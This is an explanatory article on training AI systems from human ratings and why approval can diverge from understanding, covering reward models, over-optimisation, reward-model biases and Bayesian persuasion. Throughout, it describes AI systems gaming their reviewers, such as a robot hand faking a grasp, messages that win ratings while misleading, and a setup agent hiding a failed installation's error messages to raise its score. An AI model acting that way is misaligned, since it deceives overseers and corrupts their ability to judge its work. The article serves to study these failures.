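# Training AI systems on human approval of their messages, and whether people understand what they approve

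## What is the difference between approving of a message and understanding it?

Developers train chatbots and similar AI systems partly on people's judgements of their messages. A reviewer, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user, compares or rates messages, and training makes messages like the favoured ones more common. These judgements record approval, which can be a high rating, a preference for one message over another, or the acceptance of an answer as correct. They don't record understanding, which is the reviewer's ability, after reading, to hold true beliefs with appropriate confidence, find errors, or predict what the system will do. Approval and understanding often go together, but training can increase approval without improving understanding. AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, covers how this happens and what developers could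 reward instead.

An early case involved video rather than text. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which came closer to the goal. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators could not tell the difference on a flat screen, so they rewarded this behavior. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth, which fixed that particular problem.

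Movements that looked like a grasp earned reward and so became more frequent. This could happen without the robot planning to deceive anyone. OpenAI described the case in a few sentences and a short animation and didn't report how often evaluators were fooled, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it was. The fix also depended on researchers who already knew what had gone wrong and could change the evaluators' view.

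### How training on ratings works

The robot learned by an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a system acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. For many goals, nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned the reward from people's choices instead. They had in mind tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it, such as a backflip. A simulated robot learned to do one from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of an evaluator's time. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, and it produced a less elegant flip.

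Developers of language models later adopted the method, using written messages instead of video clips. They start with a model that can already write, because it has learned from a large body of text how passages usually continue. The model produces two messages in answer to the same prompt, and a reviewer picks the better one. In the 2017 experiments, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched clips of one to two seconds, and took an average of three to five seconds to choose. They could also declare a tie or say they couldn't compare the clips. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores.

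People are too slow to judge every attempt that a system makes in training, so the developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts the reviewers' choices. Call the prompt x and the two messages A and B. The reward model gives them the scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), and the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the scores into a prediction:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(x, A)) / ( exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)) )

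Here P(A ≻ B) is the probability that the reviewer prefers A to B, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, as with chess ratings, so the scores have no natural zero. A high score means that reviewers would probably prefer the message to the alternatives, but both messages in a pair may be wrong.

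Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it so that its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the message the reviewer chose, and fitting lowers the total. The penalty is 0.31 if the model gave that message 73%, and 1.31 if it gave only 27%. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. That assumption suits errors that fall evenly on both sides, but it doesn't protect against an illusion that pushes raters' choices the same way each time, as the robot hand did.

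The last step adjusts the system itself. Training seeks the system with the highest average value of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where y is a message that the system writes in answer to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for it. The term π(y | x) is the probability that the system now gives to writing y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it. The developers choose β, a positive number that sets the price of moving away from the starting model. Suppose training has made some message 20 times as likely as it was. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the message loses 0.3 points. Averaged over the messages that the system writes, the logarithm gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

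The penalty is used because a reward model is trained on only certain kinds of output, and its predictions about unfamiliar ones may be worthless. The 2017 experiments had no such penalty. Their agents began by acting at random, so there was little reason to keep them close to their starting behaviour, and the researchers kept collecting new comparisons as the behaviour changed. When they collected comparisons only at the start, the results could be bizarre. In the video game Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same volley repeated endlessly.

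The reviewer affects this procedure only by choosing between A and B. Neither formula includes what the reviewer believed after reading. The penalty for departing from the starting model does not supply that information either, since a false message can be as typical of that model's output as a true one.

### When approval is a good guide

On simple tasks, the omission may do little harm. Christiano and colleagues could check this because their robot tasks and video games had a true score, which the agents never saw. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true score. People's comparisons were 50% to 100% as efficient as artificial ones computed from that score, except on one task with a four-legged robot, where people's comparisons worked better. The raters did not need to know how the robot or the algorithm worked, because they could see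 whether the robot was moving as it should.

The agent did worse at the game Q*bert, where it never learned to beat the first level with human raters. The researchers suspected that short clips of the game were confusing and hard to evaluate. So a rater's approval was about as useful as their understanding of the clip. OpenAI drew the same conclusion, writing that the algorithm performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

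### Four ways to measure understanding

Messages about technical work hide far more from the reviewer than a two-second clip does. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and the staff ask a coding assistant to fix the problem. The assistant reports that it has fixed the double charge and that all tests pass. But the fix works when a customer clicks the payment button twice and fails when a phone loses its connection and sends the payment again. No test covers a resent payment. There are at least four ways to check whether someone who has read the assistant's report understands the situation.

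The simplest way to test whether people understood a report is to ask them about its subject, such as whether a customer whose phone drops the connection will still pay twice. The answer is yes, so a reader who says no has come away with a false belief, however clear the report seemed. The experimenter needs to know the right answer beforehand and should also ask people who have not read the report, since a reader may have known the answer already or may have lost a true belief by reading.

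A second measure is calibrated confidence. The experimenter asks how sure the reader is that the fix works, and repeats this over many reports because calibration can't be judged from one. A reader is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the fixes they give a 70% chance do work. The experimenter also has to check whether the reader's beliefs are true, because if 70% of all fixes work, a reader who answers "70%" every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good fix from a bad one. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) defines calibration in the same way for the confidence that an AI system reports, whereas here it is applied to the reader to measure the message's effect on them.

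Detecting errors is more demanding than forming a general impression. To test it, an experimenter gives reviewers some work known to be faulty and measures the share they accept as correct, called the false positive rate. A reviewer who rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero, so the experimenter must also count how much correct work reviewers reject.

The remaining measure is how well someone who has read the report can predict what the assistant would do in other situations, such as whether it would also write "all tests pass" if it had skipped half of them. Researchers call one version of this simulatability, meaning how well a person who has read a system's explanation can predict its answers to other questions. A person might know everything about the payment bug and still predict the assistant's behavior badly, or predict it well and know nothing about payments.

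*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* draws similar distinctions. It surveys the literature on explanations and sorts the existing quantitative measures under three concepts. The "task decision boundary" separates cases where one answer is right from cases where another is. The "model decision boundary" does the same for the answers the model gives. Model error is where the two boundaries disagree. These concepts correspond roughly to true beliefs about the subject, prediction of the system, and detection of errors. Calibrated confidence is not a separate concept in this scheme. The paper also gives a theoretical reason to keep the three concepts apart. It argues that, without assumptions about people's intuitions, an explanation may improve their understanding of what the model will answer, but not of what the right answer is or where the model errs. If that is correct, a good result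 on prediction is no evidence of a good result on error detection.

A person can approve or disapprove of a message whether or not they understand it. Here are four members of the shop's staff who have read the same report.

| | Understands | Does not understand |
|---|---|---|
| **Approves** | The payments engineer sees that no test covers resent payments, accepts the fix as a stopgap, and plans the rest of the repair. | The shop manager accepts the report and believes that double charges are over. |
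| **Does not approve** | The support lead knows that most complaints come from phones with poor connections, and rejects the fix because it leaves them out. | A new developer dislikes the terse wording, rejects the report, and wrongly suspects that the fix broke refunds. |

A reward model fitted to these judgements receives the same label from the engineer and the manager, although only the engineer will do anything about the next double charge. It also receives the same label from the support lead and the new developer, although one has found the fault and the other has imagined a different one. Asking more staff would make the estimate of approval steadier, but it wouldn't show which readers understood the message. To find that out, somebody has to ask them a question about payments, or about the assistant, and mark the answer.

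### Early work on informed oversight

Alignment researchers called this problem "informed oversight" before the robot hand example illustrated it. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) listed it among eight research topics in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They asked how to train a reinforcement learner to take actions that help an overseer, such as a human, assess its performance accurately.

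In his posts on informed oversight, Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 experiments, asked for something stronger, an overseer who knows whatever the system knows about its own action. One of his examples is a system that guards a computer against attackers. Its owner gives it a high reward when no attack seems to have taken place. The system can earn that reward by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would have revealed them. An overseer who sees every bit that crosses the network may still be unable to tell which happened, because they may not recognise an attack among those bits.

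Christiano argued against giving low ratings to every action that the overseer cannot follow, because some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. A developer who forbids such actions gives up much of what the system has learned, and competitors who reward results will have more capable systems. Christiano also doubted that the rule made sense as stated, since the overseer understands some consequences of any action but not others.

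Training could also reward explanations directly. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders describes a scheme that Christiano had raised, in which the system explains each action and training maximises the sum of the overseer's evaluation of the action and a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders objects that these two goals can conflict, because a good explanation sometimes lowers the evaluation. In the case of the online shop, admitting that nobody tested re-sent payments might gain the assistant two points for informativeness but lower the score for its fix by five. Training would then favour the vaguer report. Giving informativeness more weight would correct this, provided that someone could measure it.

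How much explanations can help also depends on the task. Arbital's page on the same problem, *Informed oversight*, gives the example of a sudoku, where the system can justify its answer and developers can easily reward it for doing so. Explanations help less with steganography, the hiding of a secret message inside an innocent-looking one. A short proof can show that a text is bad, for instance by extracting the hidden message, but not that a text hides nothing.

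Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the 2016 agenda, returned to the subject in a 2020 report with David Krueger. The report examines how 29 directions for AI research might affect human survival. In discussing the first, transparency and explainability, they suggest that good measures of explainability might serve as objectives to guide or constrain training. They insist that the purpose of an explanation is to inform users and "never to appease or convince them". Developers who optimise explanations merely to convince are in effect training the system to deceive people whenever it has made a mistake.

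Critch and Krueger also wanted research to establish which features of explanations people instinctively prefer and which improve their judgement, which is the distinction between approval and understanding. Their two examples do not quite keep to this distinction, and they propose building both into training objectives. The first is simplicity, which people do tend to prefer, though a simple account of the payment fix could easily be the misleading one. The second is "exportable dependence", the usefulness of an explanation for later predictions and interventions, which is much closer to understanding. They also suggest collecting occasional human feedback on how understandable a system's explanations are, and filling the gaps with an automated estimate. But reporting that an explanation was understandable is another form of approval, and the shop manager would have reported the same.

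## How can training on ratings reward messages that mislead?

When a reward model learns from approvals like the shop manager's, two different mistakes can push a message's score too high, and three quantities are needed to tell them apart. Let w(x, y) be what the developers want from a message y in answer to a prompt x: that it is right and leaves the reader better informed. Let h(x, y) be the rating that a hurried reviewer awards, and let r(x, y) be, as before, the reward model's prediction. If all three use the same scale, then

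r − w = (r − h) + (h − w)

The term r − h is the reward model's error in predicting the reviewer's rating, and h − w is the reviewer's error in judging the message. Suppose the payment report deserves 2 out of 10, the manager gives it 7, and the reward model predicts 9. Training then overrates the report by seven points, two from the reward model's error and five from the manager's.

Researchers often treat the reward model's error and the reviewer's error as one. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define a single "proxy gap" between the true objective and the training signal, which may come from people, another AI model or an automatic check. That definition suits a survey of many kinds of training. But when the signal comes from people, collecting more ratings can reduce the reward model's error but does not reduce the reviewer's.

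### Which errors would a reviewer notice?

A reviewer can catch the reward model's own errors by reading what the system now writes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers were usually better among those that reviewers compared, a reward model may keep giving higher scores as answers get longer, even when they are far longer than any a reviewer has seen. The researchers had seen this in practice, when trained systems wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Anyone who reads such an answer can see that it is padded and will rate it down, and the next round of fitting will correct the reward model. Fresh comparisons prevented the endless Pong volleys in the same way.

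The manager's five-point error is harder to remove. If the developers show the manager the payment report again, the manager will still give it 7. More comparisons bring r closer to h, but even a reward model that predicted the manager's ratings perfectly would reproduce the whole error. Gao and colleagues cite the robot hand as an example of this kind of error.

The errors that go unnoticed therefore depend on who is reviewing and how much time they have. The payments engineer would have caught the fault that the manager missed. Raters in a hurry tend to judge what they can assess quickly. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) expected them to rely on fluency and complex wording because checking facts takes more effort. More time would help these raters, but it would not help a reviewer who has no access to the facts.

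### Why selection is enough

Ratings can favor misleading messages even when the system doesn't intend to mislead. The simplest way to use ratings is best-of-n sampling, in which the system writes n messages and the developers keep the one with the highest score. The system never changes, so it can't learn anything about its reviewers, but the messages the developers keep still differ from the average message in whatever ways earn high ratings.

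A small model makes this exact. Let U be how much a message improves the reader's understanding and A how good it appears. Both vary from message to message as standard normal variables, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reviewer's rating is

R = 0.6U + 0.8A

so the reviewer does value understanding, but appearance counts for somewhat more. The system writes 16 messages and the developers keep the best-rated. The largest of 16 normal draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's rating is 1.77 standard deviations above average. How much of that advantage carries over to U depends on the correlation between U and R:

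expected change in U = 1.77 × corr(U, R)

If understanding (U) and appearance (A) are independent, the correlation between U and the rating (R) is 0.6, and the winning message is about 1.06 above average in understanding and 1.41 above average in appearance. Choosing by rating therefore improves understanding, but the rating overstates the improvement, because 64% of the gain in rating comes from appearance. Now suppose that U and A have a negative correlation ρ, so that more informative messages tend to look worse.

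| Correlation of U and A (ρ) | Change in U | Change in A | Change in rating R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.06 | +1.41 | +1.77 |
| −0.5 | +0.49 | +1.22 | +1.27 |
| −0.75 | 0 | +1.17 | +0.93 |
| −0.8 | −0.15 | +1.17 | +0.85 |

The rating improves in every row, but with ρ at −0.8 the chosen message leaves readers understanding less than a message picked at random would. A developer who saw only the last column would think that selection had worked each time.

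This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The example also shows that selection lowers U only if U and R are negatively correlated. The covariance of U and R is 0.6 + 0.8ρ, which is negative only when ρ is below −0.75. If a rating gives understanding the weight a and appearance the weight b, both positive, the threshold for ρ is −a/b. Selection can't lower U when a reviewer gives understanding at least as much weight as appearance, because no correlation is below −1. With a hurried reviewer whose weights are 0.2 and 0.8, selection can lower U once ρ is below −0.25.

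A correlation of −0.75 is a strong trade-off, but it only has to hold among messages that a single system writes in answer to a single prompt. Good writers tend to be both clearer and more accurate than bad ones, but these drafts come from the same level of skill and may differ mainly in what they include. One draft of the payment report might include the fact that nobody tested resent payments, while another leaves this out and is more pleasant to read. Caveats, admissions of doubt and unwelcome answers all make a message more accurate but less pleasant to read. Whether they are common enough to push ρ past the threshold has to be measured, and it will differ from one kind of task to another.

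Reinforcement learning applies the same selection in many small steps. Unlike best-of-n sampling, it can lead the system to write messages that the original system would almost never have written.

### What raters reward

Hosking and colleagues studied how different errors affect people's ratings of model outputs. One group of paid raters marked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, and another group rated the same outputs for quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of material in the request lowered it much less. The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and compared the raters' error marks with their own careful marking of 300 examples for each kind of error. Raters missed factual errors overall, and they missed more of them in assertive answers.

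The cautious answers came close to the trade-off in the example. They contained fewer factual errors than ordinary answers by the authors' count, but the raters thought they contained more. The authors suggest that cautious answers had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. They excluded refusals, which the cautious instruction had raised from 3.5% to 24% of answers. Complex wording, however, went with both slightly higher ratings and fewer factual errors, so a superficial cue can sometimes lead raters to favor more accurate answers.

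Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings, because good answers may strike people as more assertive. Their evidence about training is weaker still. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive at a given quality than Command 52B, which learned from ratings by a different method. But the models differed in other ways too, and Command belongs to Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked.

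In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched the comparison datasets behind an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Expressions of uncertainty such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common among the rejected texts, so the raters mildly disfavored hedging without favoring boasts of confidence. The reward model penalized hedging much more strongly. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, phrases like "I'm certain" 0.82, and expressions of doubt −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.9 points between plain statements and expressions of doubt means that the plain statement would be chosen more than 99% of the time. The datasets and the quiz questions are too different for a direct comparison,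 but the figures suggest that a reward model can turn a slight human preference into a nearly certain one.

In a separate experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people in the United States decided whether to rely on an AI system's answer after seeing only its opening words. They relied on plain statements about as often as on expressions of certainty, nearly 90% of the time. Rewarding a model for leaving out hedges therefore in effect rewards it for sounding sure. The same researchers found that GPT-3 and Llama 2 models hedged more often than they expressed certainty before RLHF, but expressed certainty more often than they hedged afterwards.

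Raters who reject hedged texts may partly be rejecting wrong ones, which would be a good reason to dislike hedges. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models to express their confidence, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with 32% of those that expressed doubt. Counting phrases in chosen and rejected texts can't separate a dislike of hedges from a dislike of wrong answers, because the texts differ in much besides their hedges.

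### What present reward models reward

A better test keeps the answer fixed and changes only the hedge. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) did this with five reward models, including the one that then led a standard ranking and the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had examined. The study used questions with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model can reasonably score a direct correct answer above a hedged correct one, but it should score a hedged correct answer above a wrong one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. All five models scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average when that answer was hedged.

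Fein and colleagues also found that the OpenAssistant model favoured long answers, while several newer models were biased against them. The newer models' developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length but overcorrected, so the models sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. The researchers could reduce the biases about length and hedging by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal representation of the text. The same method failed for sycophancy, where it also removed useful agreement with users who were right.

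Liu, Bo and colleagues published RewardHackBench, a test with more elaborate faults, in *HARVE* (June 2026). It has 1,203 matched pairs, each with a good answer and a faulty one, and the faults follow 13 patterns. For 784 of the pairs, two New York attorneys wrote or revised legal questions and good answers, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote each answer to include one fault. Law students then checked the results. The faulty answers are on average almost exactly as long as the good ones, so a reward model can't separate them by length. The other 419 pairs come from an earlier general-purpose test.

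Eight open reward models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of the pairs held back for testing, where guessing would give 50%. The largest model was not the best overall. Accuracy varied widely with the type of fault. Six of the eight models made no errors when the faulty answer said the wrong side had to prove its case. The models did much worse with what Liu and colleagues call "hedge stripping", where the faulty answer drops words such as "likely" or "in most cases" and presents a conclusion as certain. One model scored the good answer higher in only 21% of those pairs, another in 40%, and the best in 77%. Omitting one element of a legal test was about as hard to detect. Two models also tended to favour answers with invented court cases.

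These legal pairs are the closest evidence on the trade-off between caveats and appearance, since the two answers differ by little except the caveat. But each pattern has only about 70 test pairs, so the figure for any one model and pattern is rough. Liu and colleagues tested only the reward models and did not train a system with them. They also did not ask ordinary raters to judge the pairs, so it is unclear how much of the failure the models learned from people. An attorney would notice a missing "in most cases", but if the usual raters would not, more of their ratings would leave the error uncorrected.

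### What happens when training pushes harder

A reward model with such faults may still be useful if a language model is optimised against it only lightly. Gao and colleagues measured what happens as optimisation increases. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, called the "gold" model, in place of a human reviewer. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a decline called over-optimisation.

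They measured how far the system had moved by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain, and β describes how fast the proxy loses its value as the system moves away from its starting point. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Keeping the best of n messages gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 messages and 10 for 60,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 messages, and it correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance.

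In the example with 16 messages, more selection always moves U in the same direction, so it can't produce such a peak. Gao and colleagues prove something similar for a proxy that equals the gold score plus independent noise. If the gold score is normally distributed and the noise is normal or tightly bounded, the expected gold score never falls as the proxy's score rises. They attribute the fall they observed mainly to unfamiliar text. As training moves the system away from the messages the proxy learned from, the link between the proxy's score and the gold score weakens, as with the overlong answers. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In their experiments, this penalty worked like stopping the training early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that model, though they warn that other settings might give a different result.

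The gold model was both the reviewer and the standard of truth in these experiments, so h equalled w by design. The curves therefore show only the reward model's error. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. A developer who stops at the peak gets as much approval as that reward model can deliver, but may still have a system whose messages mislead.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation also occurs in newer methods that train the system directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well when the judgements of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, replaced the gold score. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

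The other advance concerns the number of comparisons, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If gold scores vary with standard deviation σ, the average gain is at most

σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the permitted divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of K and the logarithm is smaller sets the limit. Moving the system further therefore brings nothing, and risks over-optimisation, unless the comparisons can support it. Data also becomes less valuable very quickly. With p at 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about a fifth. In experiments with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the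 predicted pattern accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

Aouad and colleagues liken the process to choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons, which is nearly the same as the example with 16 messages. For the best of 16, K is about 1.84 and their bound allows a gain of 1.92 standard deviations, slightly above the true figure of 1.77. But their bound applies to the gold score, which corresponds to the rating R, and R can rise while U falls. With the correlation at −0.8, keeping the best of 1,000 messages instead of the best of 16 would raise the gain in rating from 0.85 to 1.56 and the loss of understanding from 0.15 to 0.27.

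## What does a system learn to say when its reviewer cannot see everything?

A hurried reviewer may overrate a message because it reads well, but even a reviewer with plenty of time and perfect judgement can approve many wrong outputs if she depends on the system for her information. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), an economics paper, explained how this can happen before developers trained chatbots on ratings. In its example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants correct verdicts. The prosecutor must report the full outcome of an investigation but can choose which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. The judge knows this and is "Bayesian", meaning that she revises her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require.

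### Persuading a perfect reasoner

Suppose an AI system takes the prosecutor's place and a reviewer takes the judge's. The system's outputs are right 30% of the time, and the reviewer can't check them herself. She approves an output if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be right. With no further information, she would reject everything, since 30% is below her threshold. If the system always told her which outputs were right, she would approve 30% of all outputs.

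The system can win more approval than that by labelling every right output "looks right" and giving wrong outputs the same label 3 times in 7. It labels the other wrong outputs "looks wrong". Out of 100 outputs, the reviewer then sees the following.

| Output | Label | Number | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Looks right | 30 | Approves, correctly |
| Wrong | Looks right | 30 | Approves, mistakenly |
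| Wrong | Looks wrong | 40 | Rejects, correctly |

Half of the outputs labelled "looks right" are right, so the label raises the reviewer's confidence to 50%, which is enough for her to approve. The system gets approval 60% of the time, twice as often as it would if it were fully honest. The reviewer judges 70 outputs in 100 correctly, no better than if she had rejected everything. She approves 43% of the wrong outputs.

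The reviewer knows the labelling rule, and her confidence is perfectly calibrated. She even learns something from the labels, since any output labelled "looks wrong" is certainly wrong. But she would have rejected those outputs anyway, so the information never improves a decision. Kamenica and Gentzkow explain why the sender's best rule leaves the receiver exactly indifferent between approving and rejecting. If "looks right" made the reviewer more than 50% confident, the system could attach it to a few more wrong outputs and she would still approve.

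The rules of probability limit how often the system can convince her. Her confidence, averaged over all the outputs, has to equal the 30% she started with. Here it is 50% for 60% of the outputs and zero for the other 40%, which averages to 30%. She can therefore reach 50% confidence on at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of the outputs. If she required 90% confidence, the limit would be 0.3/0.9, or a third, and the system could get only one in 21 of its wrong outputs approved. She would then judge about 97% of all outputs correctly. So a reviewer can gain by holding to a stricter standard than she would choose just to judge each output correctly, provided that the system's training treats her standard as fixed.

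The system's advantage also depends on the reviewer giving a yes-or-no verdict. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the sender may gain whenever the receiver's action is not a linear function of her beliefs. If the reviewer instead reported her confidence as the rating, the average rating would be 30% under any labelling rule, so misleading labels would not raise it.

### Does a trained system fit these assumptions?

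The argument assumes that the sender commits to a rule before seeing the case, and that the receiver knows the rule. Without that commitment, a prosecutor would claim guilt every time, and the judge would ignore the claim and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication with such a receiver would give the sender more than commitment does, so the prosecutor can win convictions in at most 60% of cases. They think it is reasonable to assume commitment where the law or a public register enforces it. For example, American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients.

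A trained system fits the first half of the assumption fairly well. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose what to do or write, stays fixed once training ends. It will therefore mislabel wrong outputs at whatever rate training produced, while a human prosecutor might be tempted to bend the rule in a particular case.

The second half fits badly, because a reviewer sees the labels but not how often the system misapplies them. To find out, she would have to check a sample of outputs, which she can't do, and the rate also changes during training. If she somehow kept up with every change, training could push the system towards mislabelling 3 in 7 wrong outputs but no further, because her confidence would then drop below 50% and she would approve nothing. If she instead always believes that "looks right" is accurate 80% of the time, training can lead the system to attach that label to every output.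 She then approves all of them and is correct 30% of the time. The 60% ceiling therefore holds only if the reviewer knows the policy.

### Rating what seems to have happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a reviewer who does not know the system's policy and sees only part of what the system did. This condition, called partial observability, is common. For example, someone who rates a chatbot's answer based on a web search sees the answer but usually not the pages the chatbot read.

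In their model, s stands for everything that happened during a task, and G(s) is how good that was by the reviewer's own values. She sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file. From this she forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), the probability that she gives to each possible history s′. She then values what she saw at the average over those histories:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

Her choice between two observations follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with these averages as the scores. Let J(π) be the average of G when the system follows policy π, and J_obs(π) the average of G_obs. Developers want a high J. Lang and colleagues show that if each history always produces the same observation, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest J_obs. The reward model predicts her ratings perfectly here, so any gap between rating and true value is her own error.

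That gap would vanish if the reviewer knew the policy and reasoned perfectly. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs would then equal J for every policy, so the system could raise its ratings only by doing better work. Such a reviewer is like the one who reports her confidence instead of a verdict, because clever labelling can't change her average. In this model, the system can benefit from appearances only if the reviewer's belief doesn't match the policy.

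### Two ways of going wrong

The reviewer can err in either direction about a history, so Lang and colleagues define two errors:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

The first error is how much the reviewer overestimates the history, and the second is how much she underestimates it. Their averages under a policy π are written Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). The researchers use these averages to define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference policy. In their main result, the reference policy is the truly best one.

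A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with a reference policy, it increases the reviewer's overestimation (higher Ē⁺) and looks better to the reviewer (higher J_obs). The definition requires no intention to deceive.

A policy shows overjustification if it reduces underestimation (Ē⁻) but also reduces real value (J). The researchers give the example of a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour discussing what to do next. Spending the whole hour on the past week leaves the adviser better informed about it but makes worse use of the time.

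Their central result, Theorem 4.5, concerns the case where RLHF picks the wrong policy. Let π* be a truly best policy that does not have the highest J_obs, and let π_obs be a policy that has the highest J_obs but is not truly best. If each history always produces the same observation, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both:

Ē⁺(π_obs) > Ē⁺(π*) or Ē⁻(π_obs) < Ē⁻(π*)

The proof is short. Overestimation minus underestimation is simply the gap between apparent and true value, so for any policy

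Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

Writing this for both policies and subtracting gives

[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] = [J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π_obs)]

Both brackets on the right are positive because π_obs looks better than π* but is worse, so at least one bracket on the left must be positive. The policy inflates if the first is positive and overjustifies if the second is.

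The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions. It doesn't show how often RLHF picks the wrong policy or how much harm follows. But it holds however foolish the reviewer's beliefs are, because the proof doesn't depend on what she believes. Lang and colleagues note that it also applies to training directly on comparisons.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies similar accounting to agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps. It defines a policy's evaluation error as J_obs(π) − J(π), its rated value minus its true value. A worse policy can look best only if its evaluation error exceeds the best policy's by at least the difference in their true values. Developers could therefore aim to make evaluation errors similar across policies. If the errors of any two policies differed by no more than half a point, choosing the highest-rated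 policy would lose at most half a point of true value.

### The hidden error message

Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that sets up a computer. Its reviewer sees only the log. The agent installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, which adds 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a few characters to the command that discard any error messages. A failure hidden this way subtracts 6 points, because the reviewer would rather know about it.

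Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. If the log confirms that the drivers were installed but doesn't mention CUDA, the reviewer thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure. Stopping is worth 1 point in total and a hidden failure is worth −5, so she rates this log at −2, the average of the two. She rates a log that shows a failure at −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises her rating by 2 points.

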